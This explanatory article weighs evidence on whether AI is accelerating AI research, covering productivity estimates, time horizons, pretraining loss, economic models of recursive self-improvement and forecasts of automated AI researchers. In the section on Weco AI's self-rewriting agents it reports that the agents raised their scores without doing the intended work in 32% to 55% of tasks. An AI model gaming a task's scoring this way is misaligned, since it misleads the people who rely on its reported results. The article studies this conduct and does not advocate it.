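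Kwa's estimate of the gain stays between about 2.75 and 2.9 across a wide range of plausible assumptions. The gain would be far smaller if extra code were worth little without more of the other work. But researchers would then have shifted their time out of coding, and AI would have had to make each hour of coding enormously more productive for total code still to rise eightfold. In the extreme case, where every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, total code could only have doubled, so the eightfold rise rules that case out.

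This assumes that a line of code written in 2026 is equal to an older one, which is doubtful because AI may use more lines to do the same job. In an earlier METR experiment, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code for a task when they could use AI. If AI has inflated Anthropic's code by a factor of 1.83, the middle of that range, the real increase is about 4.4-fold. After also allowing for AI helping less with the most important code, Kwa estimates that researcher output has grown by a factor of 1.8 to 2.1.

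Padding can't explain the whole increase, because code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in the following quarter, when AI was already writing most of it. But people also write code they wouldn't have bothered with before. Kwa's examples from METR include completely redesigning the statistics for the sake of one check and building a tool that draws a map of a project's tasks. At Anthropic, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. An engineer thought the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but nobody would have given a person four years to make them, so it would be a mistake to count them as four years of research.

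Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents multiply a researcher's output by about 2.5. But AI progress also depends on compute for experiments, which coding agents do not supply. Under one proposed formula, which gives labour slightly more weight than compute, even a larger multiplier of 2.8 would make AI research and development only about 1.8 times as fast overall.

Kwa stresses that the assumptions are his own and that some colleagues disagree with them. He also assumes that AI helps only with code. If it also made the rest of the work 1.3 times as productive, the gain in researcher output would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. The calculation is most useful for showing how an eightfold increase in code can be consistent with a much smaller increase in progress.

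### When people say they are faster

Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March 2026. The median respondent thought they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without any AI, though the company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. In informal Slack polls in October, where staff voted with emoji, the average estimate was about 12 times. METR treated the Slack polls as very loose evidence.

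People can misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised experiment in which experienced open-source developers could use AI on some tasks and not on others. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. The models of that time were far weaker, and some of the developers had little practice with them, so the slowdown is almost no evidence about work at Anthropic today. The finding that developers misjudged AI's effect on their own speed is harder to dismiss.

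In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the company had not adequately supported its case. METR objected to the small sample, coarse questions and question framing in a staff survey on AI use. It also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. Poor surveys can lead people to underestimate risks as well as overestimate them.

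A new experiment would be better than another survey, but experiments have become difficult to run. In a follow-up to its 2025 study, METR found that developers were withholding tasks that AI could finish quickly, in case the experiment required them to do the work without AI. One compared this to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. If the experiment leaves out the tasks AI helps with most, its result will understate the benefit.

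Epoch AI got around this by studying 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whose code is public. It had AI models estimate how long each accepted change would have taken without AI. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that in the second quarter of 2026, on 8% of their working days, contributors produced work that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. On the other 92% of days, the estimate was 24 hours or less, and some of that output was presumably no more than a person could produce in a normal day without AI.

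### How long a task can an agent finish?

Many forecasts start from METR's time horizons. METR gives models tasks that people have also done, and records how long the people took. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. By Anthropic's account, the horizon was about four minutes for the company's best model in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later and 12 hours a year after that. It used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four.

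That is not direct evidence of acceleration, because equal multiples do not represent equal gains. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that took people anywhere between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth took little improvement, so a steady doubling time beyond 30 minutes represents more improvement than the same doubling time did before.

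The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. When *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, doubling times changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those task times, as large as the usual difference between people, could shift a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported horizon of 12 hours might actually be 5 hours or 28.

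METR says that capability is getting harder to measure. For their November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, described in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks are closer to the judgement that research requires, and the results suggest that a time horizon for coding should not be used to measure progress at research generally.

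OpenAI's internal data show the same unevenness. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company also warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with the growth in code and experiments. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that by November, OpenAI's agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

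The writer Ramez Naam thinks such data discredit the most popular forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated the length of task that agents can complete 80% of the time. Extrapolating from benchmarks gave 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. That was 133 times his central estimate from OpenAI's internal data, which works out at about 12 minutes. For Google, the figure would be about 9 minutes. Some of the gap arises because the extrapolation covers the best model from any company. When Naam compared the same models, the gap was still 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google.

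Naam is right that real work is messier than a benchmark, and he fairly criticizes Anthropic for publishing less of this data than OpenAI. But the 80% standard is demanding, especially if some of the tasks people give agents are impossible for anyone. It is also a poor measure of time saved, because an agent that finishes only half of its three-hour tasks can still speed up a researcher a great deal, as long as the researcher can quickly tell which ones it finished. His figures are strong evidence against the idea that agents can already work unsupervised, but much weaker evidence against METR's finding, which mostly concerns AI helping people.

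### A sudden drop in prediction error

In late November, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pretraining is the first and largest stage of making a language model, in which it learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better.

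Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. If loss was measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, the model's effective number of choices for each next piece of text shrank by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

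A sevenfold change is far larger than any in METR's study of Anthropic, and automation is only one possible explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests a more ordinary one. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. When it fixed the problem around March, it could benefit all at once from two years of ordinary human research and from computing power it had not been able to use well. If so, the steep line shows OpenAI catching up, and it should flatten again. gw calls this the "null hypothesis to beat", which seems right, although it is an outsider's reconstruction. A steep fall that continued well into 2027 would be hard to explain this way.

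Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Anthropic published its own curve in December in Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining. A company could therefore make great progress in reinforcement learning without changing its loss at all.

OpenAI's loss broke from its trend, but the broader capability indices did not. On 5 December, METR's researchers offered a hypothesis to explain this, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. They suggested that models differ in how well they use extra output, such as long written reasoning, and that loss doesn't capture this difference. Until somebody tests the hypothesis, a sevenfold increase in the rate at which loss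 falls is no reason to think that models are becoming useful seven times as fast.

### Which data would settle it

A few more models should be enough to tell whether Anthropic's faster progress will last. On Epoch AI's index, the uncertainty around a single model's score is typically three to five points wide. If Anthropic's progress fell back from 29 points a year to 15, its models would be seven points below the current trend within six months, a gap METR could probably detect. Distinguishing METR's steady doubling from dprkay's jump followed by a smaller speed-up would take a year or more, because the two paths diverge by only about four points a year.

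Time alone isn't enough to identify the cause. Companies would also need to publish, each month, how much compute their latest methods require to reach a fixed level of capability. A steady fall would show that research was improving, independent of any growth in training runs. They could also report how many experiments they run and how many of the results end up in a finished model. If the number of experiments multiplied but the number of useful results did not, agents would be producing more activity than progress. Kwa adds that companies should measure code quality and how their researchers divide their time, since a large shift away from coding would show that something else had become the bottleneck.

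An experiment would be more convincing than any of these. Individual developers may refuse to give up AI, but a company can withhold a new model from everyone for a while, as Anthropic plans to do for 14 days. It could then give the model to randomly chosen teams first and to the others later, keep compute per person equal, and have reviewers judge the results without knowing which teams had the model first. The delay between teams would need to be closer to the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for the whole industry, because two weeks is too short to see much research. This experiment would measure the new model's advantage over the previous one rather than over no AI. That comparison is more useful for recursive self-improvement, which depends on each generation being better than the last at helping to build the next. Anthropic would also have to let an outside evaluator publish the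 result.

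## Would a speed-up feed on itself or fade?

If METR is right that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, the pace could keep rising or the gain could fade. Better models help researchers find the next improvement, but the easiest improvements tend to go first. The pace keeps rising only if the help from better models grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements. A feedback loop doesn't guarantee that. Chan and colleagues point out that better computer chips have long powered better tools for designing chips. Yet computing power per dollar has grown fairly steadily, by a factor of 1.5 a year, for six decades, according to *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026).

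### The loop as an equation

Economists who study the loop start from a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A stand for the quality of AI software, measured by how little compute a company needs to reach a given level of capability. If A doubles, the company can train an equally good model with half the compute. Let R stand for research effort. Software then improves at the rate

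dA/dt = A^(1−b) × R^k

The exponent k is the return to research effort. If k is 1, twice the effort brings twice the progress, but k is usually lower because researchers repeat each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent b measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If b is 0, a given effort always improves the software by the same percentage. If b is 0.5, the same effort brings half the percentage improvement once the software is four times as good.

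While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does all of it, doubling the software's efficiency lets a company run about twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so R rises in step with A. The percentage growth rate is then proportional to A^(k−b). Growth accelerates if k is larger than b and slows down if b is larger, although the software keeps improving in both cases.

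Suppose the first doubling of software quality takes 12 months. The table shows how many months ten doublings would take, enough to make the software about a thousand times better.

| k | b | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 12 | 9 | 6 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 120 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 12 | 16 | 22 | 167 |

A change of 0.1 in k changes the total time by years, and nobody can measure k that precisely. The accelerating case takes seven and a half years, which is slower than people usually imagine an intelligence explosion. If k were 1 and b were 0.5, the ten doublings would take about 40 months and the last one about two weeks. Governments therefore need to know whether k exceeds b and by how much.

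Taken literally, the equation predicts infinitely many doublings in a finite time whenever k exceeds b, because each doubling is shorter than the last by a fixed ratio. Mathematicians call this a singularity, and in the top row of the table it arrives after about 15 years. Genewein and colleagues note that friction usually bends such curves into an S shape long before that point, but nobody knows where the bend would come for AI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that growth is also limited by the time it takes to go once round the loop, which economic models tend to neglect. Growth can become infinite in a finite period only if that time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Otherwise, progress could still be faster than exponential.

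### What past progress suggests

The ratio of k to b is easier to estimate than either exponent alone. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains the usual method. When software improves at a steady rate, growth in research effort must be just offsetting the growing difficulty, so k/b equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. If software has improved faster than effort has grown, k/b is above 1, and a fully automated loop would accelerate.

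*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the published estimates. Anson Ho and co-authors found in 2024 that the compute needed for a given capability was falling by two-thirds each year, so efficiency was tripling. Staff numbers at the frontier companies were growing two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips was growing 3.3-fold. If research effort also triples each year, k/b is 1, the threshold between speeding up and slowing down.

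But other researchers measure software progress differently. Hans Gundlach and co-authors put it at 2.5-fold a year for large training runs, which would make k/b about 0.8 if effort triples. A 2026 estimate by Ho, which covers the whole process of building a model, is tenfold a year, which would make k/b about 2.1 under the same assumption. The historical record is therefore compatible with either a fade or a rapid acceleration.

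In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, a report for the research non-profit Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that the loop could keep speeding up even if companies got no more chips. Davidson has suggested that capabilities could increase a thousandfold in a year, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. That would be about ten doublings in 12 months, so automation would also have to make the first doubling far quicker than in the table.

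The weakest part of the argument is the method's assumption that more AI researchers can substitute for better ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that, in the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. That is hard to believe. The paper instead separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it gets out of each unit of compute on those tasks. More efficient software lets more AI workers run on the same compute, but it doesn't help with tasks that none of them can do.

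### The steps that stay slow

Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl proposed for machines that run many calculations at once, shows how much those remaining tasks matter. Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI makes 80 days of that work ten times as fast. Those 80 days shrink to 8, but the other 20 don't change, so the project takes 28 days and goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so it could never go more than 5 times as fast. If AI could help with 95% of the work, the same tenfold gain would make the project 6.9 times as fast, and the limit would be 20 times.

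However, the ceiling set by Amdahl's law holds only while the division of labour stays fixed. People can redesign a project to need fewer slow steps, and the next model may be able to do some of them.

Similar arithmetic applies to the software itself. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which training depends on two processes and AI improves only one of them. Progress jumps at first, then stalls when the other process accounts for nearly all the resources training still requires. Some processes also have little room for improvement. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already uses 50% of the chip's capacity, it can become at most twice as fast. For these reasons, Cunningham and colleagues expect AI progress to come in "growth spurts", with the largest gains where results are easy to check. The recent speed-up at Anthropic could be one of these spurts.

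Compute for experiments is a harder limit, because an agent that has an idea in seconds still has to wait for a test run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and other preparatory work, and the rest for the final training of its products. If agents produce ten times as many ideas and the number of chips stays the same, most of the ideas will have to wait. Davidson told Transformer that limited compute was "the strongest objection" to a software explosion, but he worries that AI might get round it by designing smaller experiments or more efficient training. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well additional researchers can make up for scarce compute, but their results were inconclusive.

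Better algorithms may also need larger training runs to be of much use. Gundlach and co-authors found faster progress at large scales than at small ones. Cunningham and colleagues sketch an extreme version, in which an improved algorithm raises capability only while there is enough training compute to exploit it. A company that stopped adding chips would then eventually stop improving its models, however good its automated researchers were. But progress may have been faster at large scales simply because companies were planning large runs and found algorithms to suit them. If chips became scarce, they might look for other kinds.

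Data could also be a limit if, as Narayanan argues, developers need information from the real world. Davidson thinks AI research is less exposed to this problem than other fields, because AI companies produce the relevant data whenever their staff do research.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold speed-up of labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress despite the slow steps, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra estimates that speed-up by working backwards from METR's result.

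Since METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, more efficient software has to account for the whole speed-up. If software used to contribute half of total progress, it must now improve three times as fast for the total to double. If it used to contribute two-thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

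Better software depends on both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that software progress is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experimental compute. If the compute hasn't grown faster than usual, effective labour must have risen by the square of the software speed-up. A speed-up of 2 to 3 times therefore implies a 4- to 9-fold increase in effective labour.

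Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Companies used to offset the growing difficulty by hiring more people and buying more chips each year. Staff numbers are still growing at roughly the old rate, so AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra thinks the speed-up of labour may have reached about tenfold, although she calls the figure very uncertain. She means that it is as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passes, which is more than a team of ten would add, because ten people get in each other's way. Anthropic probably could not have achieved this speed-up by hiring, no matter how many people it took on.

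A tenfold speed-up is close to the average of about 12 in Anthropic's Slack polls, but four times Kwa's estimate of 2.5. AI may also help a lot with work other than coding, which Kwa mostly left out. If it doesn't, something besides labour must have contributed to the speed-up.

The most likely candidate is compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Including growth in research compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's figure of 80% to less than half.

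This would change Cotra's calculation substantially. Under Greenblatt's formula, labour would have to be 5.3 times as productive to make software improve 2.5 times as fast as before on its own. If Anthropic had also doubled its research compute relative to the earlier trend, labour would need to be only three times as productive, which is close to Kwa's figure. Tadepalli concludes that this favours rules that restrict research compute, the less favoured of Amodei's two options.

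### When weak loops add up

The only loop discussed so far is the one in which better software does better software research. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) add two more kinds of feedback. One runs between fields of research. For example, better software helps to design better chips, which then run more software research. The other runs through the economy, because higher output pays for more research.

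In their model, growth becomes explosive if all these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if no single loop is. In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, automating all software research and just 5% of research in other fields produced a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks did not change this result as long as AI took over further tasks fast enough.

The six years begin only once software research is fully automated, which is the step people disagree about most. The feedback loop also runs more slowly through money than through software, because companies have to raise the money, order chips and connect data centres to the grid, and other people can stop their projects. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

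Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes AI self-improvement with a "reproduction number", like the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. Burtsev multiplies the help a better model could give to research by the fraction that survives testing, review and integration into the next model, then divides by how much harder the research has become. Suppose a small improvement could raise research productivity by 2%, half of that survives, and the remaining research is 0.8% harder. The reproduction number is 2 × 0.5 / 0.8 = 1.25, so gains grow from one generation to the next. If a backlog of unreviewed work cuts the surviving fraction to 30%, the number falls to 0.75 and the gains die away.

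A loop can have a reproduction number above 1 even with people in it, provided they review and use the agents' work efficiently. Laws that apply only when no human is involved could therefore fail to cover a runaway speed-up. Companies can also push one another's reproduction numbers above 1. Suppose each of two companies has a reproduction number of 0.8 from its own work and gains a further 0.3 from the other's improvements, through published papers, shared tools or staff who change jobs. Neither loop would sustain itself alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1.

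In Burtsev's model, Amodei's waiting period would slow the loop but would not bring the reproduction number below 1. A gain can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each cycle, however much compute a company has, so the length of the cycle limits the pace. With a reproduction number of 1.25, a small extra gain could grow about 2.4-fold in a year with 90-day cycles, or more than 300-fold with 14-day cycles if the number stayed at 1.25 all year. It probably would not, because Burtsev expects research to get harder until the number drops below 1, perhaps after a period of very fast growth. A new scientific approach could then start the process again.

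Burtsev's scenarios are illustrations, and nobody has measured these quantities inside a frontier company.

### An agent that rewrites an agent

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that directly tested a small part of the loop. The researchers work at Weco AI, which builds such agents. A research agent is a language model plus the code around it, which controls what the agent tries next, what it remembers and how it checks its results. The team kept the models fixed and had one agent repeatedly rewrite the code of another.

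The agent under revision worked on three kinds of task: training machine-learning models, finding good solutions to hard programming-contest puzzles, and improving the prompts and code of other AI agents. It had a fixed dollar budget for each task, so a new version could not win by spending more. The rewriting agent read the earlier versions and their scores and proposed a change to the best one. The system kept the change only if the new version scored higher on data it had never seen.

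Over eight days, the rewriting agent proposed 99 changes. Seven of them raised the best grade, taking it from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, the result of two years of human work, scored 0.749. The final version also matched or beat the production agent on four outside benchmarks, including a weather-forecasting task unlike anything in the run. On a separate set of tasks, it raised its score without doing the intended work 32% of the time, compared with 55% for the starting version and 39% for the production agent. Two further runs produced fewer successful rewrites, two in one and four in the other.

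This is a good result for eight days, but comparing it with two years of human work is too generous. The starting agent was a simplified version of one that people had designed, and the production agent did the rewriting.

The run couldn't show whether improvement feeds on itself, because the rewriting agent stayed the same throughout. In the equation, A rose while R did not. As expected, there was no sign of acceleration. The first two successful changes came within six proposals, the other five took 79 more, and the last 14 proposals all failed. Srikanth and colleagues also tested the most important question about recursive self-improvement, whether an improved agent is better at making further improvements, by having one of the improved agents do the rewriting. It kept finding improvements, but the results were too noisy to tell whether it did the job better than the agent people had built.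 More runs were too expensive, so the question remains open even at this small scale.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues have estimated the strength of the loop in a real company, using Epoch AI's index of capabilities. If k/b is 1, 15% more research effort eventually makes software about 15% more efficient, which on past evidence raises a model's score by about one point. In that case, the loop sustains itself if each additional point makes research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

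The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 is 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI saved engineers any time. If AI now makes Anthropic's staff four times as productive, as they estimated in the spring, the gain is about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is still too weak to sustain an acceleration but seems to be getting stronger. The twelvefold gain in the October polls would only just reach the threshold if it came from 16 points of progress, and it probably came from more, because by then the company was using stronger models than Opus 4.8.

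The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that k/b is 1. If software is improving tenfold a year, as Ho's later estimate suggests, and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7% a point. A fourfold gain in productivity would already put the loop above that threshold. But if the true gain is only twofold, that gain comes to about 4% a point, and the loop is too weak on either estimate. Reasonable choices among published numbers give opposite answers, so no government should rely on a single calculation.

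Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, uses the same model but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. He thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. If the model's other values stay the same, this implies that AI has made research only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over those 16 points, which is lower than both Kwa's and Anthropic staff's estimates. Naam argues that ideas are getting harder to find, that companies need exponentially more resources to keep up the current pace, and that they may need better AI just to avoid slowing down.

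Cotra's calculation includes the same growing difficulty, so she and Naam disagree mainly about how much AI helps. Six weeks before METR published its finding about Anthropic, Naam wrote that there was no sign of a runaway acceleration. The finding weakens his case but doesn't refute it, because the pace of progress can double and the speed-up can still fade. Naam says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and he expects progress to be extremely fast compared with nearly any other technology. Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, wonders how much the dispute matters in practice if AI will soon outdo people at most things anyway. It matters for policy because a government has far more time to correct its mistakes if progress is fast without a runaway acceleration.

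Lambert (2026) writes in *Lossy self-improvement* that a runaway requires models that keep producing better models, gains that grow with each generation, and no loss of efficiency. He expects friction in the research process to undermine all three, so progress will look closer to a straight line than an exponential curve in hindsight. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test. But a lower error does not always make a model more useful to people, and the best researchers are good at making many ideas work together. He also thinks adding agents and compute to a problem leads to more and more repetition.

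He supports this with Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea of a "complexity brake," in which further progress gets harder as scientists understand intelligence better. Allen's evidence included the number of patents per thousand people, which peaked between 1850 and 1900. But this comparison leaves out the feedback loop, because better AI software creates more AI researchers, while filing a patent doesn't create more inventors. Lambert's claim that a runaway allows no loss of efficiency is also too strict. In the example with a reproduction number of 1.25, the loop sustained itself even though half of every gain was lost.

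Lambert's point about narrow goals is harder to answer. Mowshowitz emphasises METR's conclusion that it observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic. This is the best evidence against both Lambert and Naam, because it comes from people who saw the company's internal data. But METR was most confident about well-specified tasks, the kind on which Lambert expects agents to do well. Cunningham and colleagues think it more likely that AI will speed up such narrow work first, while judgement and the ability to learn in unfamiliar settings lag behind. They add that a narrow system might still discover a method that removes this limitation.

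### Measurements that would tell a runaway from a fade

The speed of progress doesn't show whether a speed-up will feed on itself or fade. Burtsev points out that a company with enough chips and staff can advance rapidly while its reproduction number is below 1. A loop with a number just above 1 may at first look like ordinary progress. Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold can therefore detect rapid progress, but a spurt that will fade could cross it, and the start of a runaway might not.

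A more informative measure would be how much each new model adds to research per point of capability gained. If that figure holds steady or rises from one generation to the next, and cycles get shorter, the speed-up is feeding on itself. If the figure falls, and companies have to keep adding chips and agents to maintain the same pace, the speed-up is fading. Srikanth and colleagues' last test could give an early indication at modest cost. Researchers would need to run it many times, with old and new agents doing the rewriting, to see whether the better agent is also better at making improvements.

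Outsiders also need to know what resources companies are putting into AI research. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much the companies spend on running AI models for their own research. OpenAI has said only that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents rose a hundredfold in six months. That share can't keep rising so steeply because it can't exceed 100%, so any speed-up that depends on the rise will eventually need another source. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how the company divides its compute, how much of its research AI does and how well people oversee the agents. The compute figures would help most here, particularly if other companies published comparable ones.

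To find out whether compute is the bottleneck, a company could give randomly chosen teams more researchers, more chips or both. Since that is expensive, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more progress they would expect in each case. If managers said that doubling the researchers would achieve little without more chips, a limit on research compute would probably slow the loop. If they said it would achieve nearly as much as doubling both, a company could work around that limit by running more agents on the chips it already has.

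## What forecasts of the timing are worth

A government that wants limits in place before AI research runs without people needs some idea of how long it has. Published dates range from 2027 to the mid-2030s. They vary partly because forecasters disagree about AI and partly because they are predicting different events, so two forecasts several years apart may not conflict.

### What each date refers to

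The companies' dates are goals as much as forecasts. OpenAI wants a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, Toner and colleagues report. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicts a fully automated research system made up of many agents by 2028, according to Lermen (2026). Anthropic's leaders also expect full automation by then. These goals show where a company will spend its money. OpenAI also announced its "research intern" in September, the month it had aimed for. But an intern that carries out well-defined tasks is far from a researcher that needs no direction, and OpenAI itself decides when it has met either goal.

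In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Clark estimated at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 some AI system "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". This forecast is about what a system could do, and a company might own such a system and still keep its researchers. Clark expects somebody to demonstrate this with a small model first, because frontier models cost far more and require many people's work. The evidence closest to his forecast is PostTrainBench, a test in which AI agents further train small, openly available models. In April, the best agents scored between 25% and 28%, while the versions trained by human researchers scored 51%.

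A company could also make its researchers ten times as productive while keeping all of them. On a podcast, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said he expected this in about two years. Charlie O'Neill, another AI researcher, said five to ten, because people would still have to absorb the results and decide which experiment to run next. Beren Millidge, the third guest, found Schulman's estimate plausible but gave no date of his own. These answers come from a summary that Lambert had an AI model write and published in September. Cotra thinks the speed-up of labour at Anthropic may already be about tenfold, so she and O'Neill almost certainly mean different things. She infers the speed-up from how fast the models improve, while he seems to be picturing a researcher's working day.

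The same guests also forecast when AI would surpass top human experts at all computer work. Schulman expected this in three to four years, a year or two after the tenfold gain. O'Neill gave five to ten years for both milestones. If Schulman is right, the rest of society would have a short warning after AI research became very productive, but on O'Neill's dates there might be no warning.

In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Kwa forecasts the share of research work that AI can do. In his model, people's labour goes twice as far if AI automates half the work, and a hundred times as far if it automates 99%. The model never reaches 100%, so it does not predict that human research will end in 2032.

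The earliest date comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows AI down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.

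| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers alone are worth more than the best human team without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| OpenAI | "True automated AI researcher" (a goal) | March 2028 |
| Clark | A system that could build its successor without people | 60% or more by the end of 2028 |
| Schulman | Tenfold researcher productivity | About 2028 |
| METR | More than 99% of AI research work automated | Median 2032 |
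| O'Neill | Tenfold researcher productivity | About 2031 to 2036 |

### How guesses become a date

Kwa's model is simple enough that readers can see where its date comes from. The share of work that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Kwa had to guess how steep the curve is, and assumed that going from 50% to 73% automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. Under that assumption, going from 50% to 99% takes anywhere from about a thousand times as much to more than 200 million times as much.

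Kwa estimates that effective compute was growing about 13-fold a year in January 2026, fivefold from better software and 2.6-fold from more computing power. If AI could do half the work at that time and growth continued at that rate, 99% automation would arrive between late 2028 and mid-2033, depending on a single guess. In the full model, automation also speeds up research, and growth in chips and staff slows.

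The starting point is uncertain too. Kwa assumed that AI could do between 25% and 50% of the work at the start of 2026. By the same formula, his later estimate that coding agents multiply a researcher's output by 2.5 would put that share at about 60%, and Cotra's tenfold speed-up would put it at about 90%. Kwa built the model in about 15 hours and calls its inputs educated guesses. He can't test the model against the past, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

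He is more confident that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. This forecast is more useful than the 2032 date because it holds across most of his assumptions. But much of the dispute is about whether progress will stall, since people who expect slow progress think it will, or will come close.

The AI Futures Project's own model has 33 inputs, compared with eight in Kwa's. Its main milestone used to be an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kwa points out that changing one input, which governs whether METR's time horizons will grow ever faster, could move that milestone from 2028 to 2049. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that nobody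 knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

The group's forecasts have moved quickly. In the spring, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecasts changed little in August. Then METR published its estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, and within a week the whole group expected the Superhuman AI Researcher, a more demanding milestone, in 2027. Until then, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

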